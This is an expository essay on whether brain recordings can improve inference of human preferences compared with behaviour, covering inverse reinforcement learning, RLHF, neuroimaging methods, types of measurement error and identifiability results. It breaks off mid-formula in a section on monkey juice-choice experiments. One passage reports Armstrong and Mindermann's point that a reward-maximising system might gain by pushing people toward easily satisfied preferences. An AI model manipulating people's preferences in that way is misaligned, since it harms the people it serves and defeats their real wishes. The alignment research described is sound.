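# Inferring human preferences from brain activity instead of behaviour: does it reduce error?

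## Preferences, values and how they are measured

A preference model describes what a person wants precisely enough to predict which options that person would choose or welcome. Economists use such models to judge policies, film services use them to recommend films, and AI developers use them to train systems that act on people's behalf. Nearly all the data come from behaviour, broadly defined to include purchases, clicks, ratings and answers to questions. Some researchers propose recording brain activity as well, or instead, because behaviour reflects people's mistakes, habits and constraints as well as what they value. Whether brain recordings would make the models more accurate is partly a factual question, but it also depends on what the models should be accurate about.

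Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes most mornings but tells anyone who asks that he wants to quit. An economist would conclude from his purchases that he values a packet more than the money it costs. On a questionnaire, he would say that he would rather not smoke. A brain scan taken while he looked at pictures of cigarettes would provide a third measure, the change in blood oxygen in regions that usually respond to things people want. If the signal rose, the scan would match his purchases and conflict with his questionnaire answer, but that would do little to establish what he prefers. His purchases and the scan may both reflect a craving he wishes he did not have, or his answer may be what he thinks the interviewer would like to hear.

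A *preference* is one person's ranking of options. Some people define it by what the person chooses, others by a mental state behind the choice. If the smoker buys cigarettes every day, he necessarily prefers smoking under the first definition, but under the second he might still prefer not to smoke. *Subjective value* is the worth of an option to one person at one moment, as estimated from choices, bids or brain activity. It can change within an hour, as the value of food does when a person gets hungry. A person's *values* are the broader things they care about over the long term and would endorse on reflection, such as staying healthy for their children.

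The meaning of "value" varies a good deal between papers. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats a value as a psychological fact, consisting of an outcome and a number representing how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. De Font-Reaulx invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses "values" for what is morally good or bad.

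De Font-Reaulx also gives a formula that makes the smoker's situation easier to think about. People want some things for their own sake and other things for what they lead to. The total value V of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its expected effect on everything else the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all consequences x

For a consequence x that either happens or does not, the impact is how much better or worse x is than its absence, multiplied by how much the person believes *o* changes the probability of x. If smoking has an intrinsic value of 2 and lung disease is 100 points worse than health, a man who believes that smoking raises his risk of the disease by one percentage point values smoking at 2 − 1 = 1, and smokes. If he came to believe that it raised his risk by ten percentage points, he would value it at 2 − 10 = −8 and want to stop,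 though he would enjoy cigarettes as much as before. De Font-Reaulx discusses a smoker with false beliefs of this kind and leaves open whether an AI system should serve what the person wants or what the person would want if better informed.

### Measuring preferences from behaviour

Revealed preference is the method of inferring a person's ranking of options from their actual choices. If someone takes A when B was available on the same terms, A ranks above B. With enough choices at enough different prices, an economist can construct a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person would choose over others. Gabriel credits the method with using data that an AI system can actually obtain and with a long record of study in welfare economics. He also lists its limits. It provides reliable information only about choices that people really face, so it yields little data about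 emergencies. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. And people who have been deprived all their lives may learn to want less, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

Stated-preference methods measure preferences by asking people about them. A survey might ask residents what they would pay for a cleaner river, or ask the smoker to rate his wish to quit from one to ten. Asking has a great advantage over observing purchases because it can cover options that nobody sells and situations that have never occurred. But a respondent usually loses nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer. As a compromise, laboratory experiments often ask participants to state the most they would pay for a snack. Participants know that they may have to pay, and the rules make an honest bid the best bid. Brain studies commonly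 use such bids to measure subjective value.

Reward inference comes from AI research. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and a reward function determines how much each situation earns. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. If the smoker walks past two nearer shops to one that stocks his brand, the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the longer walk earns more than stopping at a nearer shop. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, and de Font-Reaulx notes that researchers usually assume they pursue it effectively.

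Chatbot developers use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. A common assumption is that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward to be estimated. Raters then choose each answer half the time if the rewards are equal, and choose A about 73 per cent of the time if its reward is one point higher. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, the attraction is that developers can assign values to options from preferences that people have expressed. The reward model is still fitted to raters'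 clicks, which can reflect haste or misunderstanding.

### Measuring the brain

The instrument with the finest resolution is an electrode thin enough to sit beside a single neuron. It measures voltage, which lets it detect the neuron's spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Because the electrode has to be placed inside the brain, the subjects are mostly laboratory animals, plus a few patients whose doctors have implanted electrodes for medical reasons such as locating epileptic seizures. Each electrode samples a tiny part of the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, report that researchers could record nearly all of an animal's neurons individually only in a millimetre-long worm and in zebrafish.

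Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, whose magnetic properties differ slightly from those of oxygen-depleted blood, and the scanner detects the difference. The blood response takes several seconds to develop, much longer than many decisions take. According to Mineault and colleagues, fMRI and other non-invasive methods average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Most healthy adults can take part if they lie still in the scanner and have no unsuitable metal in their bodies.

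Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed electrical activity of large groups of brain cells. It shows very precisely when activity occurs but only roughly where, because the skull blurs the signal. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines near-infrared light through the scalp and infers blood oxygen from how much light comes back. It can measure only the outer layer of the brain. Both methods use cheap equipment that people can wear while they move about.

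In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) grades the main techniques for measuring people. The table gives his grades, and its first row adds single-neuron electrodes for comparison.

| Instrument | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Part of the brain | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron electrodes | One cell | Milliseconds | Cells near the probe | Animals, some surgical patients |
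| Electrodes on the brain's surface (ECoG) | Very high | High | Local cortex | Surgical patients |
| fMRI | High | Low | Whole brain | Volunteers in a scanner |
| EEG | Low | High | Cortex | Almost anyone |
| fNIRS | Low to medium | Medium | Superficial cortex | Almost anyone |

Which parts of the brain a method can reach matters as much as its resolution, because most studies of value concern a few regions that sit low or deep. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies at the base of the frontal lobe, and many of its neurons respond to the value of options. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is in the middle of the frontal lobe, and its fMRI signal often tracks subjective value. The nucleus accumbens (NAcc), a small part of the ventral striatum, is active when people anticipate reward. It lies deep in the brain, so a headset that reaches only the cortex cannot record it directly.

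A *value signal* is brain activity that rises or falls with the subjective value of an option. Experimenters might ask a volunteer to bid on fifty snacks, record the brain while each snack appears on a screen, and test whether activity in some region increases with the bids. In the research that Donoso reviews, the vmPFC responds to value across different categories of goods, which has led neuroscientists to speak of a common currency. OFC responses change with the person's current state. The ventral striatum responds to predicted reward, but studies also link it to effort and the search for novelty, so researchers must be careful when inferring a particular mental process from activity in a region. A *decoder* is a statistical model that estimates a value or choice from recorded brain activity. Researchers usually fit a decoder to examples for which they already know the bid or the choice,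 so it is calibrated against behaviour even when its final estimate comes from the brain alone.

### Four kinds of error

Let v be the quantity a researcher wants, say what a cigarette is worth to the smoker this week, and let m be one measurement of it. A simple model is

m = v + b + e

where e varies from one measurement to the next and averages out at zero, while b stays the same.

*Random error* is e. Averaging n independent measurements divides its typical size by the square root of n, so averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. In behaviour, random error occurs when, for example, the smoker is undecided one morning and a queue at the till tips the choice. In brain data, it includes variation in neurons' responses, which differ somewhat each time the same picture appears. Experimenters reduce this error by showing the picture many times.

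*Systematic error* is the b, and averaging does not reduce it. If the man under-reports his daily smoking by five cigarettes whenever a doctor asks, averaging his answers from a hundred appointments will give a very precise figure that is five too low. Scans can have systematic error too. He cannot smoke in the scanner, so he may arrive some hours after his last cigarette. Since value signals depend on a person's current state, every session could overstate what cigarettes are worth to him on an ordinary afternoon.

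*Under-determination* would remain even with perfect instruments, because several different preferences fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind do not separate them. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper called Ben takes a tin of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but the purchase alone doesn't provide that knowledge. Gabriel recounts that Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng called this problem degeneracy in inverse reinforcement learning. For any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal, including one that gives every outcome the same reward and so makes every choice equally good.

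Brain data can have the same gap. Suppose a vmPFC signal measures the smoker's total value V without noise, and V is 1. He may value the enjoyment of smoking at 2 and subtract 1 for the health risk, or he may value the enjoyment at 1 and believe smoking is harmless. The signal is the same in both cases, although a risk-free cigarette would be worth 2 to him in the first case and 1 in the second.

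*Target error* means accurately measuring something other than what one wanted to know. The till data record exactly what the man buys, but a health app that treated them as a record of his values would keep offering him cigarettes. A decoder that predicted tomorrow's purchase from his NAcc activity would have the same problem, however accurate it was, because people can buy things they don't value. Addiction is the standard example. Neither source would have a target error for a tobacco company forecasting sales, because the company wants to know what he will buy.

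So researchers first have to choose what to infer. Gabriel distinguishes six options: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. An assistant that followed the smoker's revealed preferences would fetch his cigarettes, while one that followed his interests would not. Whether an assistant that followed his informed preferences would fetch them depends on what he currently believes about lung disease.

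### The proposal to ground preference models in neuroscience

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, made an early case for bringing neuroscience into value alignment, the problem of giving an autonomous system goals compatible with human values. They accepted that such a system would learn mainly by observing people, but focused on the assumptions it starts with. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning needs some rough initial assumptions about human values. If those assumptions are closer to the truth, it may need fewer examples and so take fewer harmful actions while it learns.

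As a starting point, Sarma and Hay proposed an informal breakdown of human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The first part draws on affective neuroscience, which looks for emotional systems common to all mammals and the circuits that underlie them. One well-known list consists of seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, grief and play. Sarma and Hay regarded much of what people call values as a later product of thought and history, so they did not equate human values with mammalian ones. They also borrowed an example from negotiation theory to show why it helps to know the desire behind a stated position. Two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one asks for Indian food and the other for Italian. The first really wants spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

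The proposal depends on reliable neuroscience. In a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) noted that results in several sciences often fail to replicate, and called for an organised effort to identify the key findings about human values and try to replicate them. One of their candidates was the dispute over whether emotions are inherited programs or largely products of social inference. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) restated the idea and paired it with simulations of simple nervous systems, beginning with a worm that has 302 neurons.

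A bolder version circulates on AI alignment forums. The post *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues that the human brain is already a working example of a value-aligned system. Studying it would allow an "entirely scientific approach, requiring minimal philosophical deconfusion", whereas the post considers research on making AI systems accept correction heavily philosophical. The hope is that the brain contains clean values, or clean generators of values, that researchers could understand without understanding everything else. If it does not, the post argues, other methods face problems too, since a chatbot trained on ratings would lack some computation that human morality requires. Commenters objected that someone still has to decide what counts as a value before looking for one in the brain. One compared moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly, and doubted that it would keep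 its shape in a different hole.

Interest extended beyond forum posts. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a meeting where 16 technical researchers and specialists discussed whether tools for reading and influencing the brain could contribute to alignment. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that studying how people understand what others mean could help AI systems do what users intend rather than what they literally ask for.

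The most detailed statement is the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. One of its proposals is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that the brain's learning processes work to reduce, together with its reward functions. Researchers could then build the desirable rewards into AI systems and leave out aggression and the pursuit of power. The plan leans on a celebrated link between reinforcement learning and the brain. Neurons that release dopamine change their firing when a reward is better or worse than expected, much as the learning algorithms require. In the simplest version of the theory this prediction error is

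δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards expected from the previous situation and the new one, and γ discounts the future. V here is a forecast of reward from a situation, a narrower quantity than de Font-Reaulx's total value. Anyone who could measure δ and knew the two expectations could solve for r, and Mineault and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from dopamine signals along these lines. They also suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain data, which could help with its under-determination and with its reliance on assumptions about human rationality, though they list serious obstacles to identifying the functions at all.

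The roadmap also summarises a series of blog posts by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He would instead study the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially those behind social and moral intuitions, then edit them and install them in AI systems. He roughly estimates that 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch within a lifetime, and he thinks this part is far too complicated in adults to decipher directly.

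Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, states the general hypothesis most compactly. B is everything a person's brain does, A is the actions that others can observe, and B* is the part of B that instruments can record. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A is a projection of B. Donoso hypothesises that B* contains elements of B that are missing from A, and that AI developers could use them alongside ordinary training data to align models with human values more closely than ratings allow.

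## What choices and brain activity can reveal in theory

Suppose an office canteen offers free tea and coffee, and Nora picks tea every morning. She may prefer tea, but she would make the same choices if she were acting out of habit or wrongly believed that the coffee was stale. Advocates of brain recording hope to reduce this ambiguity. Theorists have worked out how severe it is for behaviour alone, and much of the same mathematics applies to brain data.

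### Many rewards fit one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell introduced the method as a formal problem and worked out exactly which rewards fit a given behaviour. They assumed that the agent behaves optimally and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows its *policy*, the rule for what it does in every situation. A reward function fits if no other action would ever earn more in the long run than the agent's. For Nora, tea only has to earn at least as much as coffee, so rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee fit, and so do 100 and 0, or 1 and 0.99.

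Ng and Russell picked one answer from this set by favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in most situations, as The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, explains. These rules exclude the useless answer that every drink is worth the same and make the computation efficient. But they are conventions, and nothing in Nora's behaviour shows that she prefers tea by a wide margin.

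The ambiguity matters less when a machine only has to imitate someone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a machine does not need the person's true reward function. A robot that takes over Nora's morning routine can use any reward that leads it to make tea. But if an assistant has to order for her in a café with no tea, the right choice depends on whether she drinks tea for the caffeine, the warmth or the taste.

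Observing people in more situations removes some of the ambiguity. If the canteen started charging for tea, the price at which Nora switched to coffee would show how much more she valued tea. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that combining several environments narrows down the reward for agents that choose with a certain kind of randomness. Some ambiguity remains but is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of options.

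### Dropping the assumption of rationality

The price experiment only works if Nora pursues what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could infer without knowing how rational she is. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly and can already predict everything the person will do. The observer only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

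At least three pairs fit Nora:

| Description of Nora | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are |

An assistant maximising her reward would bring tea to the first Nora and coffee to the second, and it would make no difference what it brought the third. The table could be extended to include any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything Nora does.

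Watching her in new situations does not help here. Suppose she switches to coffee once tea costs £2. A rational tea-lover would do that if tea were worth £2 more to her than coffee. Now reverse the sign of every reward, including the reward of keeping her money, and suppose that she always seeks the worst outcome. She would switch at the same price. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), from which it follows that

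−p(−R) = p(R)

The two pairs therefore produce the same behaviour in every possible environment.

Not knowing a person's preferences can lead to large losses. Suppose an assistant has to bring Nora either tea or coffee, and the reward for each lies between −1 and 1. If it always brings tea, it could lose as much as 2, because tea could be worth −1 to her and coffee 1. Always bringing coffee risks the same loss. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case average loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

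Under-determination also makes manipulation hard to detect. If an advertisement in the canteen made Nora switch to coffee, she could be a rational person who likes coffee whenever the advertisement is showing, or a tea-lover whose judgement the advertisement has disrupted. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation fit the behaviour. They add that a system trying to maximise a person's reward might gain by pushing the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, even if it assigned a low probability to those preferences being the real ones.

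### Why simplicity does not choose among the explanations

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. The anti-rational coffee-lover looks contrived, so one might expect this preference to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair (p, R), which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

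Their argument starts with any compatible pair, such as the account of Nora that a sensible friend would give. A program that contains p and R can produce the policy π by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The next step is to build pairs directly from π. For the creature of habit, the planner is simply the program for π, and the reward is zero everywhere. For the rational agent, the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the highest reward. Changing both signs gives the anti-rational agent. Each of these takes only a few more lines than π, so with K for complexity,

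K(pair built from π) ≤ K(π) + a small constant ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a slightly larger constant

The three artificial pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. One of them, the rational pair, looks sensible for Nora, but it implies that whatever a person does is exactly what they want, so a smoker must have wanted every relapse.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who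 divides behaviour into preferences and mistakes therefore adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that reasonable explanations are longer with qualitative arguments, and present it as a conjecture.

Even if the conjecture were wrong, simplicity would not identify the reward function. The pair (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour as the reasonable pair (p, R) and needs little more than two extra minus signs, so no plausible measure of simplicity would strongly favour a person's preferences over their exact opposites.

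The formal result has loopholes, but none helps much. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reasonable explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the habit explanation, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three artificial pairs, but an explanation that combined them, using the habit explanation in some situations and the rational one in others, could still meet the requirement.

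A better objection is that thinking about preferences helps people make predictions. If Nora learns that the canteen has a new coffee machine, someone who considers her beliefs and desires can guess what she might do, whereas a list of her past choices wouldn't help. A short program for predicting people might therefore contain something like preferences. This doesn't affect the theorem, because its observer has no predictions left to make. The objection might matter for a real system with limited data, but the most compact way of dividing up a person might not separate preferences from biases as people do.

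Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method of inferring preferences needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The argument is related to David Hume's claim that no description of what is implies what ought to be. Gabriel similarly argues that an AI system can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because those people could be mistaken.

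Almost any assumption that people tend to pursue what they like would rule out the anti-rational coffee-lover. The creature of habit is harder to rule out, because plenty of people do drink tea mainly from habit, and a weak assumption of rationality does not determine how much of Nora's behaviour comes from liking tea. This uncertainty hardly matters for her morning drink, but for a smoker who says he wants to quit, whether he values cigarettes depends on how much of his smoking comes from liking them.

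### How errors in the model of the person carry over

In practice, researchers assume a specific model of how people choose, usually one in which people pick better options more often, with some randomness. These models are only roughly correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a roughly correct model of the person gives a roughly correct reward.

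The error in the assumed policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the person's real policy. This standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical. The observer picks the reward parameters under which the recorded actions would be most probable, and the error in the reward is the squared distance between these parameters and the true ones.

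The first theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as setting a dial. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the reward error exceeds half the largest squared distance between candidate rewards. If the range of candidate rewards is unlimited, the error can be arbitrarily large. The recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky sample.

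An example adapted from their appendix shows how this can happen. Nora can set a tea machine anywhere from 0 (weak) to 1 (strong). She likes weak tea and behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that she hugely overrates a tiny range of settings right next to 1. People who like strong tea don't do this. An observer sees her choose 1 and infers that she likes strong tea. Because the range is so narrow, the model is still nearly perfect on average, but the inferred preference is about as wrong as it could be.

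Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happens to record. They therefore looked for assumptions that exclude them. The main one is that the probability of each action is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase cannot make it more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate will not make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

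expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

where c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward changes. A better model of the person then guarantees a lower ceiling on the error. If the divergence halves, so does the ceiling.

The assumption can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The guarantee can also be very loose. The formula they derive for people who misjudge how their actions affect the world has a multiplier of 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. In their test environment, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. The practical case therefore depends mainly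 on their experiments.

In the first set, a simulated agent crossed a small grid towards a goal worth 3 points, with lava on the way and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The researchers inferred the value of the goal while assuming that the agents had neither bias. Stronger biases produced larger errors, but small differences between the model and the agent never produced large errors in the inferred reward. The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Lunar Lander, where the researchers inferred the location of the landing pad.

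Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the real human policy. They then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce models of increasing accuracy. The estimate of the landing pad's location improved steadily as the model got closer to the human policy. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to infer only one number and could check it against the pad's true location. Nobody has a comparable way to check an estimate of what a person values. The analysis also assumes that only one reward fits best, which leaves out the ambiguity discussed above.

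Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise both that assumption and the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite order, or far apart yet rank them identically. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the ranking, such as the overall scale of the rewards. It is meant to be small only if a system could safely pursue the inferred reward in place of the true one. By this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

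A small calculation shows why the two papers can disagree. If the usual RLHF formula is right, we can calculate d, the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee, from the share of mornings on which Nora chooses tea. But suppose she prefers coffee by 0.1 and habit adds 0.2 in favour of tea. She then chooses tea on 52.5 per cent of mornings instead of 47.5 per cent, and an observer whose model omits habit concludes that she prefers tea by 0.1. The squared error in d is only 0.04, but the error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 because the inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one.

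For a single drink, Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible, since a mistake between two nearly equal options leaves Nora only slightly worse off. Skalse and Abate's worry applies more to a system that pursues only the inferred reward in many new situations. Both papers give researchers good reason to improve their models of how people choose. Some models include known biases, such as steep discounting of the future. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data and reported serious practical difficulties. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead test whether researchers can get people to express preferences in a way that fits the assumed model better.

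### What access to the brain adds

The discussion so far treats the person as a *black box*, with only the inputs and outputs visible to an observer. Armstrong describes two further kinds of access. With *white-box* access, the observer can also follow the internal mechanism, like a programmer stepping through code whose variable names have all been replaced with random strings. With *structured white-box* access, the observer also knows what the parts mean, such as which hold beliefs and which hold preferences. Brain recordings provide limited, noisy white-box access.

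Even that can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which almost certainly wins, but Bob is betting as if he had something better. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from her code whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were high or low.

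That would reveal her goal only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" really represented her probability of winning. The parts of a brain don't come with names. An observer who saw two modules feeding into a third couldn't tell from the wiring which of the two contained beliefs and which contained preferences. The observer could even label nearly the whole brain "action selection" and treat preferences as a mere conduit, which would recreate the creature of habit. Richer assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, narrow the options. There may also be no component that corresponds to preferences, which would instead be a summary that observers construct from many parts. That view is one side of a later dispute about whether preferences are mental states.

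The same problem appears in a simple equation. Let v be the value of a drink to Nora, and let n be the activity in some region of her brain while she looks at it:

n = g(v) + noise

Suppose researchers know that g is increasing, so that higher value means more activity. They can show her each drink many times and average out the noise. More activity for tea than for coffee would then fit the tea-lover, less would fit the coffee-lover, and equal activity would fit the creature of habit. No amount of choice data could distinguish these three explanations.

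*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares data sources by how much ambiguity each leaves about the reward. Adding brain data to choices can only shrink the set of rewards that fit, as long as researchers interpret both correctly. If they use the wrong g, they might exclude the true reward.

If they do not know g, most of the advantage disappears. They could replace every value v with −v, and g with the function g′(x) = g(−x), without changing the predicted brain activity, because g′(−v) = g(v). If they also reversed the planner's sign, the predicted choices would stay the same too. The data would therefore again fit a coffee-lover with a brain region that responds more strongly to things she dislikes.

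An assumption about the sign of g can be uncontroversial. Researchers might assume that a thirsty person values water more than someone who has just drunk a litre, and then look for activity that varies with thirst. The shape of g is harder to establish, because activity may also depend on attention, surprise or effort. It may even reflect the comparison between options instead of the value of each one. The next section covers an experiment on monkeys that tested this possibility. Other behavioural data, such as response times, can also help to distinguish between the candidates, but they too require a model that connects them to value.

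### Training a decoder on choices

Researchers usually train a decoder to estimate g from the person's choices or bids instead of specifying g directly. This is convenient, but it means the decoder's accuracy is judged by how well it matches those choices or bids.

Suppose that each bid y equals the true value v plus a bias b plus random error. A decoder that minimises squared error on a large amount of data learns the average bid for each pattern of brain activity n:

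average of y given n = average of v given n + average of b given n

The random error disappears, but the bias remains. If habit leads Nora to bid 50 pence too much for tea, the decoder will learn to predict a bid 50 pence too high from her brain activity for tea. Testing the decoder on her other bids will not reveal the problem, because those bids contain the same bias, and the better the decoder predicts them, the more accurately it reproduces that bias.

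A bias changes the ranking of options only if it affects some options more than others, as Nora's tea habit does. Researchers could avoid this bias by training the decoder on drinks that are new to her, for which she has no habits, and then applying it to tea. For this to work, value must relate to brain activity in the same way for new and familiar drinks. Researchers must also know in advance which choices to trust, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

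### An example of combining choices with brain data

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the truth, equals the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared. Suppose that on some scale of value, an estimate based on Nora's choices has a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a brain measure has no bias but a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 for the choice-based estimate and 0.36 for the brain measure, so the brain measure is worse when used alone.

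Combining them is better than using either. Give the choices a weight w and the brain measure a weight 1 − w. If their noise is independent,

error = 0.29w² + 0.36(1 − w)²

The error is smallest, at about 0.16, when w = 0.36/0.65, or about 0.55. Combining the two measures reduces both the bias from the choices and the noise from the brain measure. If the noise in the two measures were correlated, for example because the same mood affected both, the gain would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest error would be about 0.19.

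If researchers have trained the decoder on the same biased choices, however, both estimates have a bias of 0.5, which no weighted average can reduce. Giving the choices a weight of 0.9 minimises the noise, but this lowers the error only from 0.29 to 0.286.

| Estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Unbiased brain measure alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
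| Best average of the two | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Decoder trained on the biased choices | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Best average of choices and that decoder | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.286 |

Repeated measurement favours the unbiased brain measure. Averaging two independent sessions reduces its error to 0.18, which is lower than the error of the choices. Adding more choices can never bring their error below 0.25, because the bias remains. A decoder that has inherited the bias can't get below 0.25 either, however many sessions are averaged.

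To find the best weights, researchers need to know how large the bias is. If they also knew its direction, they could subtract it from the choices and get an error of 0.04 without any brain data. The weighted average is therefore most useful when they know roughly how large people's biases are but not their direction. If researchers used the 0.55 weight because they thought their decoder was unbiased, but it had inherited the bias, the error would be 0.33, which is worse than ignoring the brain data.

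Researchers might try to estimate the bias by comparing the two measures. Over many sessions, the choice-based estimate would average 0.5 higher than the brain measure. But the same gap would appear if the choices were accurate and the brain measure were 0.5 too low. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need evidence from outside both measures or an assumption about which one to trust.

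## Recordings of single neurons in monkeys

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether to trust choices or brain activity when the two disagree comes from monkeys. This is because experimenters can record single neurons in the OFC while a monkey chooses between drinks hundreds of times in a session, and can control exactly how much juice it gets for each choice.

### What a drop of juice is worth

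In the basic experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices offered in varying amounts. When the amounts are equal, it takes the juice it likes better, A, over the other, B. As the experimenters offer more B, the monkey chooses B more often, and at some ratio it chooses each juice half the time. That ratio is the *relative value* of the juices, ρ. If the monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B, then ρ = 3.

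Monkeys are not perfectly consistent, so researchers estimate ρ by fitting a curve to many choices. A common model, with q for the quantity of each juice, is

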